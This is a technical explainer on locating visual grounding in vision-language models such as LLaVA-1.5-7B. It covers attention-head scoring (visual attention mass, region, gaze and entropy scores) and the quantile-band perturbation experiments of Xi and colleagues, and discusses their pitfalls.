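# Locating visual grounding in vision-language models by ranking attention heads on visual attention and perturbing quantile bands

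## How image information passes through attention heads

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives an image. It turns the image into a sequence of vectors, places them among the words of the prompt and answers in text. Units called attention heads copy information from one position in this combined sequence to another, and even a small model has about a thousand of them. Researchers who want to know where a model uses its image therefore look for the heads that copy image information. A common method is to score every head by how much of its attention falls on the image, sort the heads by score, disturb some of them and see whether the answers get worse. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied this method to whole percentile bands of the ranking. When they replaced the chosen heads' attention scores with random noise,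 the models often answered about as well as before. Interpreting this result requires knowing what a head computes and what disturbing it can reveal.

### From image to answer

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, is weak by 2026 standards, but it is a convenient example because its parts are simple and much of the research on attention to images uses it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from an image encoder (CLIP, trained beforehand to match pictures with captions), a language model (Vicuna) and a projector (a small two-layer network that connects the other two).

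Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of a kitchen and asks what colour the kettle is. The encoder takes the photograph at 336 × 336 pixels and produces a 24 × 24 grid of 576 vectors, one for each patch of 14 × 14 pixels (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). The encoder's own attention covers the whole picture, so the vector for a patch of kettle also carries some context from the stove behind it.

The projector then converts each of the 576 vectors into a visual token, a vector with the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. In the original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), this was a single matrix multiplication, $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ contains the visual tokens. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the developers first train the projector on captioned images with the encoder and language model frozen, then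 adjust the language model as well.

In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens come after the system prompt and before the user's question, as *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) notes. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested models of this kind on prompts that averaged 650 tokens, of which 576 were visual. A head that spread its attention evenly over such a prompt would put 89% of it on the image without favoring image tokens over text tokens.

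The sequence now passes through the 32 layers of the language model. Each layer has an attention module, with 32 heads in this model, and a feed-forward network, and each of these adds its output to whatever was there before. In the notation of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

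$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $f$ from the feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and think of it as a communication channel: it computes nothing itself, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and with luck "red" comes out on top.

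The feed-forward network processes each position separately. Zhang and colleagues stress that attention is the only module that moves information between positions. Any information from the kettle's pixels that affects the answer must therefore have passed through at least one attention head, which is the reason for searching among heads.

### What a head computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the form of attention that these models share. Take one head, and let $x_j$ be the vector in the residual stream at position $j$ when the layer begins. (Normalisation and the encoding of word order are left out here.) Three learned matrices turn each $x_j$ into a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. For a given position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key of every position up to and including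 $i$, and a softmax turns the comparisons into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad j \le i.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a query, 128 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, and a fourth matrix, the output projection, gives the sum the right length for the residual stream:

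$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The attention term $a_i$ is the sum of $o_i$ over the layer's 32 heads. Because the heads' outputs are simply added together, an experimenter can alter one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer. This does change the input to later layers, and therefore the outputs of their heads.

If the entries of $A_{ij}$ for the 576 visual tokens add up to 0.7, then 70% of the head's attention from position $i$ falls on the image. Most rankings use this sum, the visual attention mass, but it describes only half of what the head does. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of positions to copy from (the weights $A$) is separable from what gets copied (the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$). Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a visual token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 on a word whose value vector has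 length 10. In the weighted sum of value vectors, the image's contribution has length 0.09 and the word's has length 1. The head counts as strongly visual by attention mass, even though almost all of its output comes from text.

### Which positions can receive from which

The condition $j \le i$ in the formula imposes causal masking, which means each position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. Software implements this by setting the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero.

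Because the image comes before the question, this rule prevents the visual tokens from taking in anything from the question. In every layer, their vectors are the same whether the user asks about the kettle or the curtains, so the relevant information has to be selected at later positions. Visual information can reach the answer directly, when a head copies it from a visual token to the final position, or indirectly, when one head copies it to the word "kettle" in the question and another head in a later layer passes it on. Zhang and colleagues found mostly the indirect route in LLaVA models. Lower layers brought general information about the picture to the question tokens, middle layers brought information about the objects the question asked about, and higher layers passed the result to the last position.

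A model also works in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt, about 650 positions, in parallel, and the final position yields the first token of the answer. It then generates the remaining tokens one at a time, each attending to everything before it. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, note that the image and question vectors stay fixed after the first phase and serve as context for the second. For a one-word answer, the second phase hardly matters. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cropping*, measure attention only once, at the end of prompt processing, reasoning that the evidence for a short answer does not change while the model writes it.

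A head can thus copy image content to the question tokens even though, at the last position, it puts nearly all of its attention on text. Scoring heads therefore requires choosing which positions to take the attention from. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, call this choice the attention source.

### Two senses of visual grounding

Researchers use "visual grounding" for two abilities. The narrower one is finding the image region that a phrase describes. Given "the man in the red hat", the model should indicate the right man, and benchmarks such as RefCOCO compare its region with a human annotation. Attention weights can help locate the region because every visual token has a known position in the image grid. Zhu and colleagues arrange the weights in this grid to form a heat map, which they use to crop the relevant part of the image.

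In the broad sense, an answer is grounded when it depends on the relevant content of the image rather than on language habits. A model asked the colour of a banana can say "yellow" without using the image, and it will usually be right. Zhu and colleagues describe how models rely on such habits when the visual evidence is weak, and produce fluent answers that do not fit the image.

A model can show one kind of grounding without the other. A heat map may highlight a green banana while the model answers "yellow". Whether a photograph was taken indoors is a question that depends on the image but has no single region to point to. Experiments that disturb heads and then count correct answers measure grounding in the broad sense, but only roughly, since the model would have given some of the correct answers without the image. From here on, "grounding" without qualification means the broad sense.

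### What it takes to locate something

A claim that grounding is located in a set of heads $S$ applies to a particular model and a particular kind of task. Let $D(S)$ be the accuracy the model loses when an experimenter cuts those heads off from the image. The claim requires $D(S)$ to be clearly above zero and larger than $D(R)$ for other sets $R$ of the same size and in similar places in the model. Otherwise, the experiment hasn't shown that grounding is located in $S$ in particular. The loss must also come from missing visual information rather than from a general disruption of the model's computation.

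Observing where heads attend is not enough to establish any of this. Kadir and Sonntag note that where a head attends is a correlation, and that evidence of use has to come from an intervention. For example, Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, to describe 80 photographs, and measured where the tokens of the description sent their attention. Over 60% went to the words of the request, although these made up less than 5% of the sequence and amounted to little more than "describe the image". Someone judging by attention alone would conclude that the model made little use of the picture.

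The researchers then blocked all attention from the generated tokens to the visual tokens. The model still named many of the right objects, with an F1 score of 0.4 for agreement with its original description, against a practical maximum of about 0.8. The tokens of the request had evidently taken up image information during prompt processing, and the model drew on it from there when generating the description. When the researchers instead blocked attention from the request to the visual tokens but let the generated tokens attend to them, the score fell to zero. This result may overstate how much the model relies on the request for image information, since removing a model's usual input at every layer can disrupt it for reasons unrelated to the image. But the experiment shows that attention to text can deliver visual information, which inspecting attention weights could not have shown.

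This experiment uses masking, or attention knockout, which extends the causal mask so that chosen positions can no longer attend to chosen others. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) also measures first and masks second. It takes statistical measurements of each layer, then knocks out the path from image to question in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B, because the measurements alone gave no direct causal evidence. The other main tool is steering, which forces heads to attend to a chosen region. Kadir and Sonntag insist on distinguishing the two, since masking tests necessity, or whether the model needs the heads, while steering tests steerability, or whether moving their attention changes the answer. Steering a set of heads may change the answer even if the model does not normally rely on them, and the model may need a set of heads even if steering them alone has little effect because other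 heads are redundant with them.

### The experiment in four steps

With these pieces in place, the experiment takes four steps.

1. Score. Run the model on a collection of images and questions, record the attention of every head, and reduce it to one number per head, for instance the visual attention mass from the last prompt position.
2. Sort and cut. Put the heads in order of their scores and divide the order at stated fractions. The heads between 0.3 and 0.6 of the way down form one quantile band.
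3. Perturb. Change the attention of the heads in one band and leave all other heads alone.
4. Compare. Run a benchmark again and set the result beside that of the intact model, of the other bands and, ideally, of heads picked at random.

Xi and colleagues rank heads by how little of their attention from the last position goes to text. Within a chosen range of layers, they replace the attention scores of heads in one band of that ranking with either noise or a shared attention prior, which is a single pattern computed in advance for each image. They compare accuracies on VMC-Bench, a set of 9,018 multiple-choice questions on which the intact LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 48.71%. They aimed to show that much of the attention computation is redundant, and they varied the bands partly to choose good settings for the replacement. Using these accuracies to locate visual grounding requires a further inference.

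The procedure is older than vision-language models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models and found heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word, to a verb's subject or to the rarest word in the sentence. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in an encoder lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by a negligible 0.15, and the specialised heads were the last to be removed. However, the model kept training during the removal, so the remaining heads could adapt.

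In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off the 96 encoder heads of a translation model one at a time. Only 8 of these removals made a significant difference, and half of those improved the translations. They then sorted all the heads in the model by an importance score and removed them in steps of 10%, which is very close to a band experiment. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of the heads in BERT, tested as a text classifier, before performance dropped sharply. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a possible reason from an idealised model, in which roughly one head per hidden feature is enough and the rest can be removed. This redundancy complicates any search by removal, because if removing a band has no effect, its heads may have carried no relevant information or other heads may have carried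 the same information.

In 2024, researchers began looking for attention heads that focus on images. Bi and colleagues gave nine models of the LLaVA family 5,700 counting questions with one-digit answers, and recorded how much of each head's attention went from the answer to the image. They called the heads that reliably focused on the image visual heads. Others have since described localisation heads, gaze heads and visual retrieval heads, and Kadir and Sonntag observe that most such heads were found by ranking heads by their attention patterns. Michel and colleagues had instead ranked heads by how sensitive the model's error was to each one, so a high rank was itself some evidence of an effect. A high rank for visual attention doesn't provide that evidence, so any causal evidence has to come from the perturbation and the comparison.

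## Scoring heads by their attention to the image

For a prompt of 650 tokens, each head computes more than 200,000 attention weights. Reducing them to a single score discards most of the detail, and researchers differ on what to keep. Some add up all the attention on the image. Others count only attention to the part of the image that the question asks about, or prefer heads whose attention forms a compact patch. The choice matters because these scores often pick out different heads.

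### Visual attention mass

The simplest score is the visual attention mass. Let $V$ be the set of visual tokens and $Q$ the set of positions in the attention source. For head $h$,

$$m_h = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\,\sum_{j \in V} A^{h}_{ij}.$$

Researchers usually also average $m_h$ over a set of prompts. The score counts all attention to the image equally, whether it falls on the kettle or on the wall behind it.

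Published versions differ mainly in $Q$. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use only the last text token, which they take to represent the whole sentence. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, average over the text tokens. Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, average over the tokens of the model's written response because they want to detect where the model misreads a chart or document while reasoning about it.

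Few heads have a high visual mass. Kang and colleagues averaged each head's mass over 1,000 RefCOCO examples, sorted the heads and set a threshold where the sorted curve bends most sharply. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the threshold was 0.24. A head that spread its attention evenly would have a visual mass of about 0.9, so a head can count as strongly visual while giving the image much less than an even share. In the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, Kadir and Sonntag found that sets of 100 heads selected for attending to relevant image regions put about 17% to 24% of their attention on the image, compared with 3% to 7% for random sets from the same layers.

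Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, use a ratio: the average weight on a visual token divided by the average weight on a token of any kind. An even spread gives a ratio of 1. Because a head's weights add up to one, the ratio for a prompt of $M$ tokens is simply

$$R_h = \frac{M}{|V|}\, m_h .$$

Within one prompt, it therefore ranks the heads in the same order as the visual mass. The two rankings can differ when researchers average over prompts with different proportions of visual tokens.

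### Non-visual attention mass

Xi and colleagues score heads by their non-visual attention mass instead:

$$s_h = -\frac{\bar n_h}{|\mathcal{N}|}, \qquad \bar n_h = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} n_h(b).$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in a batch, and $n_h(b)$ is the total attention that head $h$ sends from the last query position of example $b$ to the positions in $\mathcal{N}$. This set contains the prompt's non-visual positions, both before and after the image. The minus sign gives the highest score to the head with the least attention on these positions. The researchers chose this score to intervene on heads less dominated by text, and they apply it separately within each layer they alter.

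To compare it with the visual mass, split a head's attention from the last position into three parts: $m$ on the image, $n$ on the rest of the prompt and $g$ on the text generated so far. These add up to one. At the end of the prompt the model has not generated anything, so $g = 0$ and $n = 1 - m$. For a single example, the score becomes

$$s_h = -\frac{1 - m}{|\mathcal{N}|},$$

which rises whenever $m$ rises. Ranking by low non-visual mass and ranking by high visual mass then give exactly the same order.

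Once generation begins, $n = 1 - m - g$, and the score becomes

$$s_h = -\frac{1 - m - g}{|\mathcal{N}|}.$$

This ranks heads by $m + g$, so attention to the model's own output raises a head's score as much as attention to the image does. A head that attends mostly to the generated text can therefore be mistaken for a visual one. Adding the generated tokens to $\mathcal{N}$ or ranking by $m$ directly would fix this.

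The effect on the experiment depends on when the heads are ranked. Xi and colleagues call the last query position "the current decoding step", and their general description of attention includes previously generated tokens, but $\mathcal{N}$ stops at the end of the prompt. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the first decoding step determines the answer and the two rankings agree. The two rankings can yield different heads if the model writes several paragraphs of reasoning first and the researchers update the ranking during generation.

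Averaging over prompts can also make the rankings differ at the end of the prompt. The formula uses a single $|\mathcal{N}|$ for the whole batch, which does not cause a difference, but dividing by each prompt's own number of text tokens would give short prompts more weight. Suppose one head puts 0.5 of its attention on text in a prompt with 50 text tokens and 0.2 in a prompt with 100, while another head puts 0.2 and 0.6 on text in the same two prompts. The first head has the lower average non-visual mass, 0.35 against 0.40, but the higher average per text token, 0.006 against 0.005.

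Neither ranking separates idle heads from heads that process text. When a head has nothing useful to copy, it often puts nearly all of its attention on the first token of the prompt, a common attention sink. Because the first token belongs to $\mathcal{N}$, such a head counts as a text head, as do heads that copy information from the question. Kadir and Sonntag separate the two groups by selecting one set of 100 heads for attention to the first token and another for attention to text. In a masking test, only the second set proved important for a question answerable from text. The low end of a visual ranking therefore mixes the two groups, and a band taken from it may include heads that do not process language.

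### Attention to a known region

If researchers know which part of the image a question concerns, they can count only the attention to that part. Kadir and Sonntag give a general form for such scores, which for $X$ examples amounts to

$$M_h = \frac{1}{X}\sum_{x=1}^{X}\,\sum_{j \in T_x} \bar A^{h}_{j}(x).$$

Here $T_x$ is the set of visual tokens in the target region of example $x$, and $\bar A^{h}_{j}(x)$ is the average weight that the positions in the attention source place on token $j$. For the question about the colour of the kettle, $T_x$ contains the tokens that cover the kettle, so attention to the rest of the kitchen adds nothing to a head's score.

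Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, use comic strips to obtain known regions. They join six panels side by side and ask what is happening in the first panel, then the second, and so on. For each question they record how much attention the final prompt token sends to each panel. Let $A_{k,j}$ be the mass on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips. The gaze score is

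$$\text{GazeScore}_h = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A^{h}_{k,k}.$$

A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the image gets a gaze score of 0.9 if that attention always goes to the panel the question is about. It scores only 0.15 if the attention always goes to the first panel, which is the right one for one question in six, or if it is spread evenly over the six panels. The gaze score therefore favours heads whose attention moves with the question, which can only be detected by using more than one question.

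Gandikota and Bau use raw attention because dividing by a head's total image attention could select heads that are nearly inactive. Such a head might put a thousandth of its attention on the image and distribute that thousandth perfectly among the panels. The relevant region attention ratio of Peng and colleagues would give this head the highest possible value, because it divides the average weight on a token in the relevant region by the average weight across all visual tokens. They use the ratio to check heads they selected in other ways, and it requires annotated regions.

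In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask models to write the coordinates of a box around a described object, then measure attention from the output tokens to the visual tokens inside the annotated box. They also express most earlier scores in one general formula with three choices: which tokens' outgoing attention to use, how to summarise the attention to the region, and how to combine examples.

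For the second choice, some scores add up the weights in the region, while others only check whether the most attended token lies inside it. A head with 0.40 of its attention on the first token and 0.35 spread over the kettle gets 0.35 from the sum and zero from the check. For the third choice, researchers can average the scores across examples or count how often a head ranks near the top. Counting favours a head that is reliably good over one that is outstanding on a few examples.

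### Concentration and change

Region scores need annotated images. Without annotations, researchers can look for heads whose image attention is compact, on the assumption that a compact patch usually covers an object. Kang and colleagues measure this with spatial entropy. They arrange the weights from the last text token in the image grid, mark every cell above the average and join neighbouring marked cells, including diagonal neighbours, into connected components $C_1, \dots, C_n$. The spatial entropy is

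$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(C_i)\log P(C_i), \qquad P(C_i) = \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_{k}|C_k|}.$$

If all the marked cells form one block, the entropy is zero. Four blocks of equal size give $\log 4$, about 1.39. The entropy measures fragmentation, not size or position, so a single block covering half the image and a single small block in an irrelevant corner would each give zero.

The researchers leave out the first two layers and all heads below the mass threshold. On each of 1,000 examples, they select the ten remaining heads with the lowest entropy, then rank heads by how often they are selected. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 ranks first. Although the score does not use the correct region, the attention of heads selected more often also tended to overlap better with the annotated object, with rank correlations above 0.7 in every model they tested. Compactness is therefore a reasonable stand-in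 for finding the right object on RefCOCO, where every phrase describes an object, but it would be less suitable for a question about the whole scene.

Peng and colleagues instead use the ordinary entropy of the weights on the image. They first divide the weights by their sum, so that the amount of attention should not affect the result:

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{k \in V} a_k}, \qquad H_{\text{img}} = -\sum_{j \in V} \tilde a_j \log \tilde a_j .$$

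With 576 visual tokens, the entropy of a head's image attention ranges from zero, when all of it falls on one token, to $\log 576 \approx 6.36$, when it is spread evenly. On questions about text in photographs, total image attention and entropy rose together in all five models examined, with average correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. This suggests that ranking heads by total image attention alone favours those that spread their attention widely over the image.

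To correct for this, the researchers take the half of each layer's heads with the highest ratio $R$ and, from these, choose the heads with the lowest $H_{\text{img}}/R$. The fitted lines pass almost through the origin, so a head exactly on the line has roughly the same quotient whatever its $R$, about 6 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Heads with a low quotient therefore give the image more attention than is usual for their entropy.

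A line through the origin is surprising, however. It implies that heads with very little image attention concentrate that little on a few tokens, which nothing in the definitions requires. The line would be much less surprising if the entropy came from weights that did not add up to one. For a head with visual mass $m$,

$$-\sum_{j \in V} a_j \log a_j = m\,\bigl(H_{\text{img}} - \log m\bigr),$$

which tends to grow with the mass. A perfectly even spread over 576 tokens gives 0.87 when $m = 0.1$ and 5.26 when $m = 0.8$, although the shape of the attention is the same. The formula in the paper does normalise the weights, so this explains the result only if the code departs from it. But the correlation needs an independent check. Yang and colleagues give an entropy formula without this normalisation, and its values therefore mix how much a group of heads attends to the image with how widely.

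Cho and colleagues look for change during generation. They keep the 50 heads with the highest average visual mass over the response, then rank these by

$$\text{div}(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1 - \cos(\mathbf a_{h,t}, \bar{\mathbf a}_h)\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf a_{h,t}$ is the head's attention over the image at response token $t$ and $\bar{\mathbf a}_h$ is its average over all $T$ tokens. A head that attends to the same places throughout scores zero. Like the gaze score, this favours heads whose attention moves, but it needs no known regions, so it cannot tell whether the attention moves to the right place. Cosine similarity ignores the amount of attention, and the preliminary selection by mass keeps out heads that hardly attend to the image.

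### Five heads in different orders

Suppose a model is partway through a long answer about the kettle, which covers a tenth of the image. The table shows how five invented heads distribute their attention from the current position. In each row, the four middle columns add up to one, and the last column gives the share of image attention that falls on the kettle.

| Head | First token | Image | Question | Generated text | Kettle |
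|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wide | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| Object | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.360 |
| Question | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.120 |
| Idle | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.030 |
| Recent | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.008 |

The next table ranks the attention heads from most to least visual under five scores. For the second score, the non-visual part of the prompt is the first token and the question.

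| Score | Order |
|---|---|
| Visual mass | Wide, Object, Question, Idle, Recent |
| Low non-visual mass in the prompt | Recent, Wide, Object, Question, Idle |
| Visual mass, leaving out the first token | Wide, Idle, Object, Question, Recent |
| Mass on the kettle | Object, Question, Wide, Idle, Recent |
| Kettle relative to the image average | Object, Question, Idle, Recent, Wide |

The Recent head moves from last place to first when the score changes from visual mass to low non-visual mass. It puts only 0.11 of its attention on the prompt's text, because 0.85 goes to the answer so far. Someone who perturbed the top of this ranking would disturb a head that attends mostly to the model's own output, and might blame the resulting errors on lost visual information. If attention were measured at the end of the prompt, there would be no generated text yet. If the head then attended to the latest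 words of the question instead, both scores would rank it near the bottom.

Idle ranks fourth by visual mass but second if the first token is excluded, because the image receives 0.06 of the remaining 0.10 of attention. Which ranking is fairer depends on the norm of the first token's value vector, which neither score takes into account.

Wide has the most image attention but comes last when the score depends only on how that attention is distributed, because it attends to the kettle no more than to any other part of the picture. With Kang and colleagues' threshold of 0.24, only Wide and Object would remain, and Object would come first if its attention formed a single block and Wide's broke into several.

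### Choices that change the selected heads

Besides a formula, a researcher has to choose the attention source, the wording of the questions and the images. Kadir and Sonntag measured how much these choices matter in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads. They scored attention to a known panel in a strip of six. Their questions either asked what is happening in a numbered panel or named an object, as in "Find the truck." They took attention from the last prompt token, the query tokens or the answer tokens, and used strips of either comic panels or ordinary photographs. Combining these options gives twelve scores.

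For each score they selected the 100 highest-ranked heads. To see how much two selections made with the same score would overlap, they split the data into random halves and scored the heads on each half. The two selections shared 96 to 99 heads, whereas two random sets of 100 from the whole model would share about nine.

Replacing comics with photographs, or the reverse, kept a median of 84 heads. Changing the type of question kept a median of 55, and changing the attention source kept 49. Changing the images therefore had the least effect, although comic panels and photographs look very different.

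The number of heads kept when the type of question changed depended strongly on the source of attention, which the median of 55 does not show. Only 35 to 37 heads were kept with attention from the last prompt token, compared with 73 to 79 with attention from the query tokens. The last token's selections also shared only 36 to 51 heads with those from the other two sources, which shared 70 to 79 with each other. This fits the indirect route from the image through the question to the last position. A score taken at the question tokens can find heads that bring in the visual information, while a score taken at the last token may miss them.

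Other comparisons also show that "visual heads" can mean quite different sets:

- Gandikota and Bau compared the top 100 heads by their gaze score with the top 100 from two earlier methods, one of them based on the spatial entropy of Kang and colleagues. Only 13 heads appeared in all three sets.
- Kadir and Sonntag compared the gaze heads with heads chosen by attention from a referring query to its target. The two top-20 sets for Qwen3-VL-8B had two heads in common. In seven other models, the top-100 sets shared between 25 and 86 heads, so the disagreement varies a good deal from model to model.
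- They also selected the 100 heads with the most attention to the image as a whole. These shared only 38 to 48 heads with the sets chosen by attention from query tokens to the target region. Total visual mass is a poor substitute for a region score, at least in this model.

Using more examples would not resolve these disagreements. Park and colleagues recovered nearly the same top 20 heads from five to ten annotated examples as from 200. When they varied their score and tested the selected heads by masking, the attention source made the largest difference, while how they summarised the region and combined examples mattered little. A ranking can thus be highly repeatable and still depend on the attention source, which the researcher chooses before collecting any data.

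Averaging over source positions can also give a relevant head a low score. Suppose a head sends all its attention to the image from the word "kettle" and none from the other nine words of a question. It carries the information the question requires, but its average visual mass over the question is 0.1. Taking the maximum over positions would find this head, but it could also give high scores to heads that attend to the image from one unimportant word.

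These findings are relevant to the percentile bands of Xi and colleagues, who score heads by their attention from the last position to the whole image. Kadir and Sonntag measured overlaps in a different model and for attention to specific regions, so their numbers may not apply to these bands. But the selection of heads depended most on the question when they measured attention from the last position, and VMC-Bench combines questions from 20 datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to charts and documents. The same head could therefore fall into one band when ranked on questions about photographs and into another when ranked on questions about charts.

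## Cutting the ranking into quantile bands

Researchers have to divide a ranking of a thousand heads into groups before they can perturb it. Most take one group from the top, such as the 20 or 100 highest-scoring heads. Xi and colleagues instead cut the ranking at fixed fractions and tested five bands. Three of them each cover 30% of the ranking and start at 0.0, 0.3 and 0.6, a wider one runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and the last is the whole ranking. The cuts determine how many heads each test includes and which layers they come from.

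### From ranks to bands

Take a layer $\ell$ with $H$ heads, sort them by score from lowest to highest and number their places $r = 0, 1, \dots, H-1$. The band from $a$ to $b$ is then

$$B_\ell(a,b) = \{\,h : a \le r_\ell(h)/H < b\,\}.$$

Xi and colleagues form this band separately in every layer they alter, then perturb all the selected heads together. With $L$ altered layers, this is about $(b-a)\,H\,L$ heads, depending on rounding. In a layer of 32 heads, the three 30% bands given by the formula contain 10, 10 and 9 heads, leaving 3 outside the bands.

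Quantile 0 probably marks the heads that attend mainly to text, and 1 the most visual heads, though their description is ambiguous. When they discuss their results, they describe the lower quantiles as heads that attend mainly to text. Sorting their scores from lowest to highest also gives this order. But they also write that their selection mainly targets heads with little attention to non-visual tokens, and they give 0.0–0.3 as an example of a band, which suggests that the most visual heads come first. The statement in the results is better evidence because it concerns the bands they tested. If the order were reversed, the label 0.3–0.6 would refer to the heads now at 0.4–0.7, and 0.0–0.3 would contain the most visual heads instead of the least.

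On this reading, only one of the five bands, 0.0–1.0, includes the last tenth of the ranking, so no test isolates the most visual heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are the top three heads of each layer, the kind that top-k studies select.

The bands also overlap. The 0.2–0.8 band contains all of 0.3–0.6 plus heads on either side, so a difference between their results could come from how many heads were perturbed or which ones. Non-overlapping bands of equal width avoid this problem.

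### One label, very different shares

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. Xi and colleagues alter layers 18 to 23, which contain 192 heads. A 30% band is therefore about 58 heads and a 60% band about 115.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has fewer heads but many more altered layers. Its language model has 28 layers with 28 heads each, or 784 in total, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Layers are counted from 0, so altering layers 1 to 27 leaves out only layer 0. Those 27 layers contain 756 heads, and 30% of these is about 227.

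The table gives the same count for other models that Xi and colleagues tested. Percentages are of all heads in the language model.

| Model | Layers × heads | Layers altered | 30% band | 60% band |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 × 32 | 18–23 | 58 (5.6%) | 115 (11.3%) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 28 × 28 | 21–27 | 59 (7.5%) | 118 (15.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 × 40 | 1–27 | 324 (12.7%) | 648 (25.3%) |
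| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 × 16 | 1–27 | 130 (22.5%) | 259 (45.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 × 28 | 1–27 | 227 (28.9%) | 454 (57.9%) |

A band labeled 30% covers five times as large a share of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a wider band can contain fewer heads. For their main results with noise, Xi and colleagues perturb 115 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the band 0.2–0.8, and 227 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the narrower band 0.3–0.6.

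The bands also cover different fractions of each model's depth. Layers 1 to 27 are nearly the whole of the 7B Qwen model, but in the 32B model they leave the last 36 layers intact. If the 32B model tolerates perturbing a band better, the reason may be those intact layers rather than its size.

Even when two bands have the same number of heads in the same layers, drawing conclusions from their accuracies requires several assumptions, none of which is quite true: that every layer has the same share of visual heads, that heads in a band are alike, that their role changes steadily with rank, that a head keeps its rank from prompt to prompt, and that heads act separately.

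### Ranking within layers or across the model

Ranking heads within each layer gives every band the same number of heads from a given layer, apart from rounding, so depth alone can't explain a difference between bands. This matters because perturbing early layers can do more damage than perturbing late ones, regardless of what the heads do.

The drawback of ranking heads within each layer is that a head's band depends on the other heads in its layer. Suppose the heads in one layer give the image between 2% and 10% of their attention, while those in another give it between 30% and 80%. A head with 9% in the first layer falls in the top band, while a head with 35% in the second falls in the bottom band. A ranking across the whole model would place the second head above the first.

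Such differences between layers are common. In LLaVA models, Bi and colleagues found high attention to the image in the first layers, less after that, a second rise in the intermediate layers and a decline towards the end, although a few heads at the output again attended strongly to the image. *RECAP* (2026) studies models whose attention returns to the image during reasoning, and measures each head's share of the attention to the image when this return is strongest. The top ten heads account for at least 53% of that attention but make up at most 4% of all heads, and they cluster in the middle third of the layers. A band that takes a fixed number of heads from each layer therefore leaves out some heads from layers rich in visual heads and includes weaker ones from other layers.

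The problem is probably smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the six altered layers are adjacent, than across 27 layers of a Qwen model. As a compromise, Bi and colleagues divided the layers into early, middle and late thirds and took the top heads from each. Kadir and Sonntag took the top 20 or 100 heads of the whole model in some tests and one to three heads per layer in others. To check a whole-model selection for effects of depth, they compared it with a random selection with the same number of heads in each layer.

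### A few high scores and many low ones

A quantile gives a head's position in the ranking but not the gap between its score and the next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, measured such gaps in six models. They hid a piece of text or an image in a prompt of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, asked a question about it and recorded each head's attention from the question to the hidden item. They then replaced the question with "N/A" and subtracted the attention they measured, to remove attention that didn't depend on the question.

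The scores were strongly right-skewed, with a few heads scoring very high and most scoring close to zero. Depending on the model and task, between 4.4% and 10.2% of the heads accounted for half of the total positive score. In Qwen3-VL-8B on image retrieval, the median score rounded to zero, the third quartile was 0.0045 and the maximum was 0.097. The score rises more than twentyfold within the top quarter, but around half the heads are practically tied at the bottom, so cutting the lower half into bands would sort heads by differences too small to matter.

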